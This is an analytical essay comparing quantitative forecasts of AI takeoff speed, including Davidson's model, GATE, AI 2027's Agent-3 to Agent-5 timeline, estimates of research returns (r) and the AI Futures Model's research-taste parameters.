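GATE could also predict progress that is too slow, because its research equation does not include AI researchers. In the model, AI speeds up research only by making the economy richer. As Potlogea and Ho point out, this means software could improve by several orders of magnitude in a year only if the whole economy grew at an absurd rate, such as 1,000% a year. And once the largest training run is big enough for every task to be automated cheaply, further training has no use in the model. GATE therefore cannot estimate the time from AGI to superintelligence. The AI Futures Project discusses both models as forecasts of when AGI will arrive and treats progress after that as a separate, less developed subject.

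Both dates depend heavily on inputs that have been changing. According to the AI Futures Project, Davidson's model originally put AGI in 2040 with his own settings, but compute and algorithms then improved faster than he had assumed. Updated inputs move the date to the late 2020s or early 2030s. Faster growth also shortens the time from partial to full automation. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Davidson and Houlden later assumed, crossing the gap of four orders of magnitude in the example takes 4 years at constant growth, or 1.6 years if automation speeds up that growth. But the training requirement remains a guess, and the AI Futures Project now considers trends in benchmark scores better evidence for it than comparisons with the brain.

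### From orders of magnitude to systems

Neither model represents separate AI systems. Davidson's model tracks the rising effective compute of the largest training run, and GATE assumes a single run that never ends. Epoch AI concedes that GATE's assumption is clearly false but argues that it makes little difference to the results, because training compute grows so fast that the most recent additions account for most of the total, however a company divides them into runs.

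The gap can be converted into model generations if a generation means a fixed jump in compute. The 300-fold jump from GPT-2 to GPT-3 is about 2.5 orders of magnitude, so Davidson's best-guess gap is about 1.6 such jumps, with a range from 0.4 to 3.2, and GATE's is about 2.4. These figures depend on the underlying gap estimates, and one of Davidson's reasons for a gap of around this size was his guess that two more jumps like GPT-3 might be enough. They also count only generations before AGI. After AGI, Davidson expected AI's total cognitive output to rise by several orders of magnitude, but much of that increase could come from running more copies of one system.

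A count of model generations would be more useful for alignment if it showed which systems were dangerous. Davidson's framework can estimate when AI could do 30% of research and development, but he notes that it cannot directly predict when AI will understand its own situation, become superhuman at deception or be able to kill everyone. He thinks AI would very likely be able to disempower humanity by the time it can do all cognitive tasks (AGI), so some of the generations that matter most for safety may come before then.

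The assumption of smooth growth is also least realistic near full automation. In the worked example, the last tenfold increase takes about ten weeks, while Davidson mentions training runs that last several months. A company might make the whole increase within one run, with no intermediate system to study. Or it might have to finish one run and start another, which would take longer than the smooth curve allows.

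## How does AI 2027 get from automated coding to superintelligence in nine months?

*AI 2027* names and dates individual AI systems, unlike Davidson's model and GATE, so readers can count both the months and the successors. In the ending where OpenBrain keeps racing, the company automates coding in March 2027 and has superintelligence in December, two systems later. Kokotajlo and Lifland's *Takeoff Forecast* explains why progress might be this fast, although its median is slightly longer, about a year.

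### From Agent-3 to Agent-5

| Month in 2027 | Leading system | Milestone | State of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Agent-3 | Superhuman coder (SC) | Uplift of 4; people still choose the experiments |
| June | Agent-3 | None | Uplift of 10; most human researchers can no longer contribute |
| August | Unclear | Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | Uplift of 25 |
| September | Agent-4 | None | Uplift of 50; a year of software progress every week |
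| November | Agent-5 | Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) | 400,000 copies share one memory |
| December | Agent-5 | Superintelligence (ASI) | No new system |

In March, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders at 30 times human speed. Agent-3 still lacks research taste, but OpenBrain can now quickly build exercises to train this skill. In one exercise, about a thousand copies get a few hundred chips and a set of research problems, and they score higher for more impressive results.

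Agent-3's copies then discover much more efficient ways for an AI to learn, which leads to Agent-4. Each copy of Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human. The 300,000 copies think about 50 times as fast as people, but a shortage of compute for experiments limits the research speedup to a factor of 50. Agent-4 eventually works out how its own neural network functions and rewrites much of it as readable code, producing Agent-5.

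Agent-5 qualifies as a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) in November. OpenBrain has not explicitly trained it in other fields, but it can quickly teach itself to surpass the top experts there. By mid-2028 it has finished rewiring itself and is far beyond human geniuses in every field, but it is still called Agent-5.

The superhuman coder has two successors, Agent-4 and then Agent-5. Counting from the SAR milestone is harder, because OpenBrain reaches it in August but Agent-4 isn't named until September. Two systems follow the first SAR if it was a late version of Agent-3, but only one does if it was an early Agent-4.

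The count also depends on treating each named model as a separate system. OpenBrain already updates Agent-2 daily, and in June it decides to keep training Agent-3 almost continuously rather than start new giant training runs. The AI Futures Project describes Agent-4 as starting out as a copy of Agent-3 and then getting more and better training. But in a footnote to the PDF version, Agent-4's architecture takes about three weeks to train on a large part of the company's chips, which sounds like a fresh run. Kokotajlo and Lifland write that there is generally no retraining from scratch after the superhuman coder. If only full training runs count, Agent-3 therefore has either one successor or none.

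AI 2027 also has less than one generation if a generation is a 70-fold increase in training compute, like the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The footnote implies that Agent-4 takes about 4×10^28 operations to train, ten times as many as Agent-1. Most of the improvement in the scenario comes from better algorithms.

### Dividing human years by uplift

To estimate the time between milestones, Kokotajlo and Lifland imagine that OpenBrain has a superhuman coder but may not use it for research, so its human researchers have to build a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) themselves, with the same chips and no larger training run. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how many years that would take, then divide by the AI R&D uplift, which rises as the AI improves. They do the same for the next two steps.

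| Step | Human-only time, median | 80% range | Uplift, start to end | Simulated time with AI, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC to SAR | 4 years, with a 15% chance of zero | 1.5 to 10 years, if not zero | 5 to 25 | 3.6 months |
| SAR to SIAR | 19 years | 2.3 to 380 years | 25 to 250 | 3.6 months |
| SIAR to ASI | 95 years | 2.4 to 1,000,000 years | 250 to 2,000 | 1.9 months |

The human-only medians add up to 118 years. (*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl’s Law*, a critique whose title refers to the limit that slow steps place on any speedup, describes the total as well over a century.)

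A short calculation, which is not in the forecast, comes close to the simulated times. Suppose the uplift rises by the same percentage with each equal portion of the work. If people alone would need H years, and the uplift goes from a to b, the step takes:

time = H × (1/a − 1/b) / ln(b/a)

This formula gives 4 × (1/5 − 1/25) / ln 5 years, or about 4.8 months, for the step from SC to SAR. The step would take 9.6 months if the uplift stayed at 5, and 1.9 months if it were 25 from the start. The same formula gives 3.6 months from SAR to SIAR and 1.9 months from SIAR to ASI, so the three steps total about ten months.

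Each step requires about five times as much human work as the one before but takes less time, because the speedup from AI grows even faster than the work. If the speedup stayed at 25 times, the 114 years of human work between a superhuman AI researcher and superintelligence would take more than four and a half years.

Dividing by the uplift makes sense here because both numbers refer to the same stage of research. An uplift of 25 compares AI with people who face the same remaining problems. Lifland told AXRP that the project's original forecast of when AI would automate coding got this wrong by assuming that software progress speeds up in proportion to the uplift, ignoring that improvements get harder to find.

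### Nine months, ten months or a year

The forecast's median date for superintelligence is April 2028, 13 months after the superhuman coder. But the simulated medians for the three steps add up to about nine months, and the short calculation gives ten months.

The difference between nine and ten months comes mostly from the 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a SAR. The short calculation leaves this out, and including it lowers the median time to reach SAR from nearly five months to about four.

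The median total is longer than the sum of the steps' medians because each step has a small chance of taking very long. If two steps are each equally likely to take 1, 2 or 12 months, each has a median of 2 months, but the median for both together is 13 months, because more often than not at least one of them takes 12. For the same reason, Lifland warned on AXRP against calculating a forecaster's median gap by subtracting one median date from another.

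The team had already fixed the story's dates when Kokotajlo and Lifland made their last adjustments to the forecast, so the scenario's nine months did not come from the simulation. Lifland told AXRP that making the takeoff twice as fast or slow would have required a lot of rewriting, though the forecast did influence the spacing of the milestones.

| Milestone | Date in the scenario | Forecast's median | Forecast's 80% range |
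|---|---|---|---|
| SAR | August 2027 | July 2027 | March 2027 to March 2028 |
| SIAR | November 2027 | November 2027 | May 2027 to 2034 |
| ASI | December 2027 | April 2028 | June 2027 to after 2100 |

The scenario and the forecast both put SIAR in November 2027, so they differ only in how long the step from there to superintelligence takes. If it takes one month, the formula implies about 50 years of human-only work instead of 95, a small difference given a range that runs to a million years. *Introducing AI 2027*, a summary on scenario co-author Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, puts superintelligence in early 2028, between the two dates.

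### Where the human-only years come from

Kokotajlo and Lifland base the four years from SC to SAR on their judgment of what a superhuman coder would still lack. They give a 25% chance that it needs only new training exercises that use no more compute than before, which would take people about 2 years to build. They give a 30% chance that the exercises need much more compute, so that people would first have to make training more efficient, and another 30% chance that the missing skill requires a scientific advance, such as learning from far less data. They guess that either of these would take about 5 years. As a precedent, they cite game-playing AI, which overcame several similar barriers between AlphaGo and the much more data-efficient EfficientZero, a span they count as about a decade.

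For the step from SAR to SIAR they use a formula. They assume that by the time AI matches OpenBrain's median researcher, the field will have put in the equivalent of about 10 years of research at its 2025 pace. People alone would then need about 5 more years to reach a SAR, which raises the total from 10 to 15, a factor of 1.5. By definition, the jump from SAR to SIAR is twice as large as the jump from the median researcher to SAR, so the total has to grow by that factor twice more:

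15 × 1.5 × 1.5 − 15 ≈ 19 years

The result is very sensitive to the 5-year input, for which Kokotajlo and Lifland give an 80% range of 1 to 25 years. The formula gives 2.3 years for an input of 1 and about 390 for an input of 25, close to their published range of 2.3 to 380.

AI 2027 measures the step from a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) to artificial superintelligence (ASI) in jumps the size of the one from a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) to a SIAR. It counts slightly less than one jump for surpassing the best people in a whole field rather than one company's researchers, and about half a jump for extending that skill to all other cognitive work. It uses a median of 1.5 jumps, which gives about 80 years of human-only research with the central values. The full simulation gives 95 years.

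The estimated number of jumps ranges from 0.3 to 7.5. At 7.5, the formula gives about 15,000 human-only years, and pessimistic values for the earlier steps can raise that to a million. Kokotajlo and Lifland think the upper end is probably too high. Lifland told AXRP that the human-only years are the method's biggest weakness, because it is hard to know how to ask anyone about them.

### Where the uplifts come from

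Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how much the superhuman coder would speed up AI research by multiplying guesses about five effects. Faster coding would let a company concentrate its chips on the most urgent project (1.5 to 3 times as fast), run smaller experiments (1.2 to 2), waste less compute (1.2 to 2) and design more informative experiments (1.1 to 1.5). Identical copies might also share blind spots, which would slow research (0.8 to 1). The product is 5.8, which they lowered to 5. Extending this method to the SAR gave a speedup of 417, which they thought was too high, so they relied on surveys instead.

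One survey-based estimate starts with researchers who work 30 times as fast but have no additional chips, so they have a thirtieth of the compute per hour of work. In a poll of six AI safety researchers, the median answer was that a tenth of the compute would slow their work to 60% of its current speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed 40% for researchers at leading AI companies and extrapolated to 22% for a thirtieth of the compute. (Their formula gives 26%, a small difference compared with the other uncertainties.) Thirty times 22% is about 7. They multiplied this by 3 for having more copies and by 2.5 for making every copy as good as the best researcher, then roughly halved it for lack of diversity, which gave an overall speedup of 26 times.

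The other estimate comes from interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. They considered a company with 30 AI copies of each employee, all working 30 times as fast, and estimated an overall speedup of about 5 on average. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled this to convert it from all AI progress to software progress, then multiplied by the same 2.5 for researcher quality, which gave a speedup of 24.

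Kokotajlo and Lifland were surprised that the two results agreed so closely, and settled on 25. Both estimates use the factor of 2.5, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. That factor comes from a survey of eight friends who work or used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The median answer was that a company with only its best researchers would progress 6.25 times as fast as one with only median researchers. Kokotajlo and Lifland took the square root, 2.5, because real companies employ a mixture.

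The same survey gave a factor of 3.25 for research taste alone. Squaring this gives about 10, which takes the uplift from 25 at the SAR to 250 at the SIAR. AI 2027 then uses a further factor of 8 for superintelligence, reduced from a higher figure to allow for diminishing returns. Every uplift from the SAR onward therefore depends partly on a survey of eight people.

### How far the answer could move

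The simulation treats the uplifts as exact, so even its very wide range leaves out a major source of uncertainty. One survey-based estimate of the uplift at the SAR has a 90% range of 8 to 139. If the later uplifts scale in proportion, the formula gives about 25 months from SC to ASI for an uplift of 8 and less than 4 months for an uplift of 139.

The treatment of diminishing returns matters about as much. Kokotajlo and Lifland also consider a case in which people need 10 years instead of 5 to get from a median researcher to a SAR. The human-only time from SAR to SIAR then rises from 19 to 60 years, and with AI speeding up the research, the step takes about 11 months instead of 3.6. Their central case implies that each doubling of total research effort doubles the value of the AI's research labor four times. Davidson's comparable figure was about 2 in 2022 and had fallen to 1.2 by the time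 Kokotajlo and Lifland wrote.

AI 2027 defends the higher figure by arguing that Davidson mainly measures how much less compute new methods need to match old results, and so misses abilities that old methods couldn't reach with any amount of compute. It gives the example that Magnus Carlsen could study chess for billions of years and still lose to the best chess programs. This is a good reason to think Davidson's figure is too low, but it doesn't show that the right one is 4. AI 2027 also keeps the figure constant from SAR to SIAR, although it predicts that the figure will fall as AI approaches the limits of intelligence.

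Holding compute fixed mostly affects the slow outcomes. A company can add a limited number of chips in a year, but over several decades it would add enough to help wherever software progress had stalled. The forecast's probability of no superintelligence before 2100 therefore accounts only for software progress. In the scenario, OpenBrain's compute keeps growing at its normal pace. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which replaced this forecast, also allows for this growth.

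Kokotajlo and Lifland also asked professional forecasters at FutureSearch about the first two steps. Their combined medians were 0.55 years from SC to SAR and 1 year from SAR to SIAR, compared with 0.3 years for each in the main forecast. The forecasters thought people alone would need 11.5 years to get from SAR to SIAR, less than the main forecast's 19, so they must have expected AI to help much less. Only three or four people answered each question, but their doubts are about how much AI speeds up research, which the simulation does not vary.

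The forecast also assumes that the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. Lifland explained on AXRP that early automation of coding would suggest that AI needs relatively little compute and algorithmic progress to improve, which would make the later steps quicker too. The median of about a year for a 2027 arrival would therefore be too short if the coder arrived in, say, 2035.

The AI Futures Project writes in the scenario that the progress it describes for 2027 could plausibly happen up to about five times slower or faster. The nine months from automated coding to superintelligence could then be anything from under two months to nearly four years. The forecast's 80% range is much wider on the slow side, from three months to more than 70 years. Kokotajlo and Lifland forecast the time between milestones but not how many successor systems would be needed to reach them, so the two systems after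 Agent-3 are a detail of the story with no estimate of uncertainty.

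## Can better software alone carry AI to superintelligence?

Kokotajlo and Lifland forecast a short gap because they expect automated AI researchers to speed up progress faster than improvements get harder to find. Eth and Davidson (2025) examine this expectation in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, written for the research group Forethought. They ask whether software progress would accelerate or fizzle out if AI could do every task in AI research but the supply of chips stayed fixed.

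### Two runs of the feedback loop

Eth and Davidson illustrate the loop with a single AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough new ideas to double the efficiency of AI software, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers.

Suppose each doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before. The second doubling takes six papers, which two researchers write in three months. The third takes 18, which four researchers write in four and a half months. The work grows faster than the workforce, so progress slows.

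Now suppose each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last. The second doubling takes a month and a half, and the third takes just over a month. Each takes three quarters as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into eight months. Yudkowsky's 1996 series with w = 1.5 has the same sum, but in years instead of months.

Eth and Davidson describe the difference with r, the measure of returns to research from Davidson's 2023 model. It is the number of times software doubles when total research doubles, and it determines w, the growth in work from one doubling to the next:

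w = 2^(1/r)

In the first run r is about 0.63, and in the second it is about 1.7. The dividing line is r = 1, where w is 2 and every doubling takes equally long. (The AI Futures Project later adopted a version of this condition based on research taste.)

Outside the example, Eth and Davidson use "software doubles" more broadly. It means either that a company can run twice as many copies of its AI on the same chips, or that the copies become smarter by enough to help research as much as doubling their number would.

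They estimate that software efficiency was doubling about every six months when they wrote. The chips that train a leading AI system can afterwards run a huge number of copies of it, probably millions by the time AI can do all AI research, so they expect the pace to jump at that point. For illustration they assume that the first doubling after full automation takes one month. They work through r = 0.7 and r = 3, and the same formula gives the other two rows:

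| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for a 32-fold improvement | Time for infinitely many doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 10 months | Infinite |
| 1 | Same | 5 months | Infinite |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 4 months | 9 months |
| 3 | 37% shorter | 2.4 months | 2.7 months |

Whether r is 1 or 1.2 makes little difference to how long the first 32-fold improvement takes. The starting pace matters more. An r below 1 rules out runaway progress, but software could still improve very quickly for a year. Eth and Davidson give an example in which r is only 0.9 but the first doubling takes three days. Progress slows from the start, but software still doubles 30 times in the first year, about as many doublings as in five years at their estimate of the present rate.

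Physical limits would keep any real run from reaching infinity, and Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that the infinity also depends on treating improvement as continuous. In practice, an AI has to find an improvement and put it to use before that improvement can help with the next one. If this cycle has a minimum length, only a finite number of cycles fit into a year, and each adds a finite amount. Growth can still be faster than exponential. For example, if each cycle squared the level of software, three cycles would take it from 10 to 100 million. The minimum length depends partly on how long training takes.

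### What past research suggests about r

Human researchers already do the work that AI would take over, so their record is evidence about r. A quick way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort.

Efficiency is the easier half to measure, though estimates vary. Eth and Davidson report that the compute needed to train an image-recognition system to a given standard halved every 9 months according to Epoch AI, but every 16 months according to OpenAI, which studied a shorter period. For language models, Epoch AI estimated 8 months, with a 95% interval from 5 to 14, excluding improvements made after initial training, such as fine-tuning and better prompts. The price of running a language model of fixed ability halved every 3.6 months, partly because of cheaper chips and thinner profit margins. Eth and Davidson's figure of six months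 is a compromise between the 8-month and 3.6-month figures.

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, made the most careful estimates of r. They used an equation of the same form as GATE's law of research returns:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

Here A is software efficiency, I is research effort and θ is a constant. A higher β means the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster, and a lower λ means researchers working in parallel duplicate more of each other's work. The ratio λ/β is r.

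| Field | Central estimate of r | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 90% interval 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (efficiency in using data) | 1.6 | 90% interval 0.5 to 3.7 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | 90% interval 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 90% interval 0.2 to 3.1 |
| The chess program Stockfish | 0.8 | Standard error 0.15 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only the interval for logic solvers is entirely above 1, and these solvers typically don't use the deep learning behind current AI. There is no estimate for language models, but Eth and Davidson mention a preliminary internal analysis at Epoch AI suggesting that r for language models is at least as high as for image recognition.

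The first four estimates rest on very little data. For each field, Erdil and colleagues had one average rate of improvement over a period of 4 to 21 years, and they measured research effort by counting the people who published papers on the subject. They warn that the results depend on how research effort is measured. The results also depend on the efficiency trend. Using OpenAI's rate of improvement for image recognition instead of Epoch AI's, with the same growth in the number of researchers, would lower the quick estimate of r from about 1.45 to about 0.8.

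Chess has much better data, with 255 measurements of Stockfish's strength and daily records of how many tests its developers ran. It is also the only field where the central estimate is below 1, although the data can't rule out a value of 1 or slightly more. The quick method gives 2.4 for chess, almost three times the result of the full analysis. That is a reason to be wary of quick estimates for language models, where nobody has published a record as detailed as Stockfish's.

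AI companies also acquired far more chips during those years. If some of the progress came from running more experiments on them, researchers alone achieved less than these figures imply, and r would be lower with a fixed supply of chips.

Eth and Davidson nevertheless adjust r upwards. They think fine-tuning and other improvements made after the main training run could raise r by up to a factor of two, because they multiply the gains from better training. New abilities that efficiency measures miss might double it again. Their best guess is that r is around 1 to 4, with high uncertainty. Both adjustments seem to be in the right direction, but their size is a judgment, and without them the evidence would be compatible with r above or below 1.

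### A 2026 estimate

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tested whether AI progress can already sustain its own acceleration while people still do much of the research. In their model it can if three numbers multiply to more than 1:

- the return to research, meaning the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of all research inputs
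- the proportional increase in research effort from one more point of AI capability
- the points of capability gained from a given proportional improvement in software

They estimate the return to research at about 1, because software efficiency, the number of researchers and the compute for experiments have each roughly tripled every year. This return is similar to r, but they count compute as a research input, whereas Erdil and colleagues mostly counted people. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rises about 6.5 points each time effective compute grows 2.7-fold. To meet the condition, each additional point must then make research at least 15% more productive.

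The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI sped up engineers. Anthropic's April 2026 staff survey reported a fourfold uplift, which works out to about 9% a point over those 16 points. An uplift of roughly tenfold would have been needed to meet the condition, and Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

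This conclusion depends heavily on how fast software is improving. Cunningham and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that efficiency triples each year, which covers only the main training run. Epoch AI's best guess for all software progress is tenfold a year. If that is right and research inputs still triple, the return to research rises to about 2.1 and the threshold drops to about 7% a point. A true fourfold uplift would then be enough, but a twofold uplift, at about 4% a point, would not. But research inputs may also be growing faster now, which would lower the estimated return. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months.

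Full automation would strengthen the second factor. If total research effort then rose in proportion to software efficiency, only the return to research would matter, and an estimate of 1 is exactly at the threshold for a self-sustaining loop. If a shortage of chips for experiments limited research effort, the loop would fall below that threshold. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining but is getting stronger, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) interprets the preliminary evidence as showing that a software-driven explosion is possible, and argues that governments should urgently prepare for one. Neither position depends on a precise estimate of r.

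### How much progress in the first year?

Even if r starts above 1, it has to fall eventually, because a fixed set of chips limits what any software can do. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden estimate how far progress would get before then. They start from AI that can replace each researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies, all thinking 30 times as fast. This is easier to reach than the April 2025 definition of a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), which requires every copy to match the company's best researcher.

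They ran a simulation many times with different values for three uncertain inputs:

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speedup of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| r at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of progress | 6 | About 10 | 16 |

Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance of more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten years of progress in that time.

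A "year of progress" here means the progress AI has recently made per year from all sources, or about a tenfold increase in effective compute. Davidson and Houlden assume that software normally supplies half of it and additional compute the other half. After full automation, their model includes only software improvements, so each year of progress requires two years' worth of software improvement at the usual rate. Three years of progress in one year therefore requires software to improve six times as fast as usual on average.

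Even if progress never accelerated, the median initial speedup of 8 would give four years of progress in the first year, more than the three needed. A speedup of 6 would give three. Davidson and Houlden's distribution treats equal ratios as equally likely (2 to 4 is as likely as 16 to 32), which gives a 60% chance that the initial speedup is above 6. The same kind of distribution gives a 58% chance that r starts above 1, meaning that progress accelerates. The chance of getting three years of progress in one therefore depends at least as much on how useful the first automated researchers are as on whether progress then feeds on itself.

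Acceleration matters more for the ten-year outcome, but it would typically be brief. Suppose r starts at the median of 1.2 and falls steadily to zero over ten years of progress. It drops below 1 after less than two years of progress, and from then on each doubling takes longer than the last. If r starts at 3.6, it stays above 1 for about seven years of progress.

The distance to the limits is the most speculative of the three inputs. Eth and Davidson compare AI with the human brain, which they estimate uses about 10^24 operations between birth and productive adulthood. The largest training runs were close to 10^26 in early 2025, so matching the efficiency of human learning would allow at least a hundredfold improvement. But nothing suggests that the brain is as efficient as a learner can be. Davidson and Houlden estimated how much further software could go by interviewing people about possible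 improvements beyond the brain's efficiency and asking others to review the results.

In an online discussion of the paper, one author accepted that the true uncertainty about the limits is much wider than the simulated range, and that a wider range would put more probability on really dramatic explosions. The effect could be considerable, because the limits are less than ten years of progress away in about half of the simulations, so no speedup could produce the ten-year outcome in those cases.

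### From years of progress to superintelligence

Davidson and Houlden forecast an amount of progress, but it is unclear how much progress superintelligence requires. Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimate of 114 years from a SAR to superintelligence doesn't settle this, because the two forecasts define years differently. Kokotajlo and Lifland count years of human-only research, which become less productive as research gets harder. Each of Davidson and Houlden's years represents the same tenfold gain, a pace companies achieved while rapidly adding researchers and chips. Ten of those years could therefore cover much more than a tenth of the distance from a SAR to superintelligence.

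Ord points out that many of these models describe a "labour explosion", in which a given set of chips can run more and more human-level researchers but the researchers don't get smarter. A billion such researchers would not by themselves count as superintelligence under the AI Futures Project's definition. They would still have to discover how to build a better mind. Ord considers the efficiency models something of a lower bound, because automated researchers could work on intelligence as well as efficiency and would presumably choose the better mix.

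That argument assumes that smarter systems are possible on the available chips. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only if training compute grows with them. With fixed compute, capability would eventually stop rising no matter how good the algorithms became. Past progress has depended partly on scale in this way. But they note that researchers may have found methods that suit large training runs because the runs kept getting larger, and that automated researchers with a fixed supply of chips would look for other methods.

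If a generation is a 70-fold jump in effective compute, like the jump in raw compute from GPT-3 to GPT-4, then three years of progress is about 1.6 generations and ten years is about 5.4. But a company could build any number of separate systems in that time.

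## How did the AI 2027 authors revise their estimate?

In December 2025 the *AI 2027* authors replaced their forecast with the AI Futures Model. Models of software efficiency don't specify how much extra efficiency improves an AI's research. The new model estimates this using research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. The AI Futures Project lists Kokotajlo, Lifland, Brendan Halstead and Alex Kastner as the model's authors. Lifland's median gap from the automated coder (AC) to superintelligence is now about two years. The 2025 forecast had a median of about one year, but that gap was measured from the superhuman coder, a later milestone.

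### Three stages

The first stage ends with the automated coder. To estimate when that will happen, the authors extrapolate the trend in METR's measurements of "time horizon", the length of coding task (measured by how long it takes a skilled human) that an AI can complete with a given reliability. They also guess how long a horizon an automated coder would need.

The second stage runs from AC to the superhuman AI researcher (SAR). AI replaces the weakest researchers first, so the company's average taste rises slowly at first and faster once everyone relies on the AI's judgment. The length of this stage depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good the AI's taste is when it reaches AC, and how quickly that taste improves.

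In the third stage, AI improves itself until it nears the limits of intelligence. In some simulated runs, AI goes from SAR to superintelligence in months. In others, self-improvement slows, and the company needs more chips to go further.

The biggest change since *AI 2027* was to the dates. With Lifland's median settings, the forecast arrival of the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. According to the AI Futures Project, about two of those five years come from assuming that AI speeds up research less before it can do all the coding, partly because the old model had ignored diminishing returns. Revised parameter estimates, slower growth in chips and staff, and the need for compute to run experiments each account for about one more year. The gap between automated AI research and superintelligence also grew, mainly because of a separate change, a new way of estimating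 whether AI progress would speed itself up.

### Why taste matters more than coding

The model multiplies two things together:

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

Throughput depends on both coding labor and compute for experiments, and a shortage of either limits it. In *Summary of the AI Futures Model* (2026), METR researcher Thomas Kwa writes that four times as many AI coders count as only twice as much coding labor, and ten times as much experiment compute counts as about 4.5 times as much. On AXRP, Lifland recalled that unlimited coding labor would make research roughly 15 times as fast in the model. The 90% range for this input is 2 to 201.

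Better research taste helps even when compute is scarce, because it makes each experiment more valuable. With five times the taste, the company gets five times as much research from the same compute. Lifland therefore expects a very fast intelligence explosion would come mostly from better taste.

How far taste can rise is uncertain. *On the Possibility of a Tastularity* argues that it could go far beyond the human range, because tiny differences between human brains already produce huge differences in taste. The model gives a median researcher a taste of 1 and a one-in-a-thousand researcher, about three standard deviations higher, a taste of 3.7. It multiplies taste by the same factor for each further standard deviation, at least until taste nears an upper limit. A superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) would be roughly nine standard deviations above the median, where taste would be about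 3.7³, or 50.

Kwa says he has no idea whether such a researcher would have ideas 50 times as good. A member of the model's team replied with a survey of 12 people, in which taste rose by about as much per standard deviation near the top of the human range as lower down. The survey supports the rule among humans, but it provides little evidence about a mind far outside that range.

One reader of Kwa's summary raised a different problem, arguing that taste comes from experience with experiments and becomes outdated as a field moves on to questions those experiments didn't cover. If so, faster progress would also make taste outdated sooner, and AI researchers would have to keep using scarce compute to renew it.

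### When progress feeds on itself

Whether taste alone can make progress accelerate depends on two numbers, which Lifland calls M and beta (β):

- M is the number of orders of magnitude of research effort that AI gains, through better taste, from one order of magnitude of software efficiency.
- β is the number of orders of magnitude by which all the research done so far must grow to produce one order of magnitude of software efficiency.

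With Lifland's median settings in December 2025, M was 0.248 and β was 0.315. To make its software ten times as efficient, the company has to multiply its accumulated research by 10^0.315, or about 2.1. The same tenfold gain improves its taste by a factor of 10^0.248, or about 1.8. The research required grows slightly faster than the company's ability to do it, so each tenfold gain takes longer than the one before.

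The same reasoning gives the time between doublings of AI R&D uplift. Suppose that chips and coding ability stay fixed, so that uplift rises only with taste. To double its taste, an AI needs software that is 2^(1/M) times as efficient, and for that the accumulated research has to grow by a factor of 2^(β/M). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(β/M) times as much new research as the last. But the AI now does research twice as fast, which halves the time. If b is the length of one doubling divided by the length of the previous one, then:

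b = 2^(β/M) / 2 = 2^(β/M − 1)

When M is greater than β, b is below 1 and each doubling takes less time than the last. The AI Futures Project calls this a "taste-only singularity". Lifland's median settings give b = 2^(0.315/0.248 − 1), or about 1.2, so each doubling takes about 20% longer than the last. In the 2025 forecast, b was about 0.7.

For example, suppose the first doubling of uplift takes one month. In *AI 2027*, uplift rises 80-fold between the SAR and superintelligence, which is slightly more than six doublings.

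| b | Where the value comes from | Time for six doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Lowest value the model allows | 2 months |
| 0.7 | *AI 2027* | 3 months |
| 1 | Dividing line | 6 months |
| 1.2 | AI Futures Model, median settings | 10 months |

The ratio M/β corresponds to Eth and Davidson's r. Here it is about 0.8, below their best guess of 1 to 4. The two figures are not quite comparable, because Eth and Davidson measure improvements by the equivalent number of extra parallel researchers, which the AI Futures Project considers a much less natural unit than taste.

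Most of the increase from 0.7 to 1.2 seems to come from a lower estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves. This is the most important input to the gap, and the authors now estimate it by analogy with how fast AI has passed through the human range in other fields. Lifland said on AXRP that nobody had really studied how fast AI improves at research taste itself, at least publicly.

The value of b is also very uncertain. In 38% of the simulations it is below 1, so improvements in research taste alone are enough to make progress accelerate. In 17% it is below 0.7, which is at least as aggressive as *AI 2027*.

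### From the model to a forecast

In practice, chips and coding don't stay fixed. The company's growing compute speeds up takeoff because the company can run more experiments and because more training compute improves taste. With M at 0.248, tripling training compute would raise taste by about 31% even if nobody improved the algorithms. A run with b above 1 can therefore still reach superintelligence fairly soon.

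Growing compute also produces fewer very fast and very slow takeoffs than in the 2025 forecast. The new model gives a 38% chance that the step from superhuman coder to superintelligence is at least as fast as the 2025 median. (Coincidentally, 38% of runs also accelerate on taste alone.) Since that chance is below half, the median time for this step is longer than in the 2025 forecast, even with the same start and end points.

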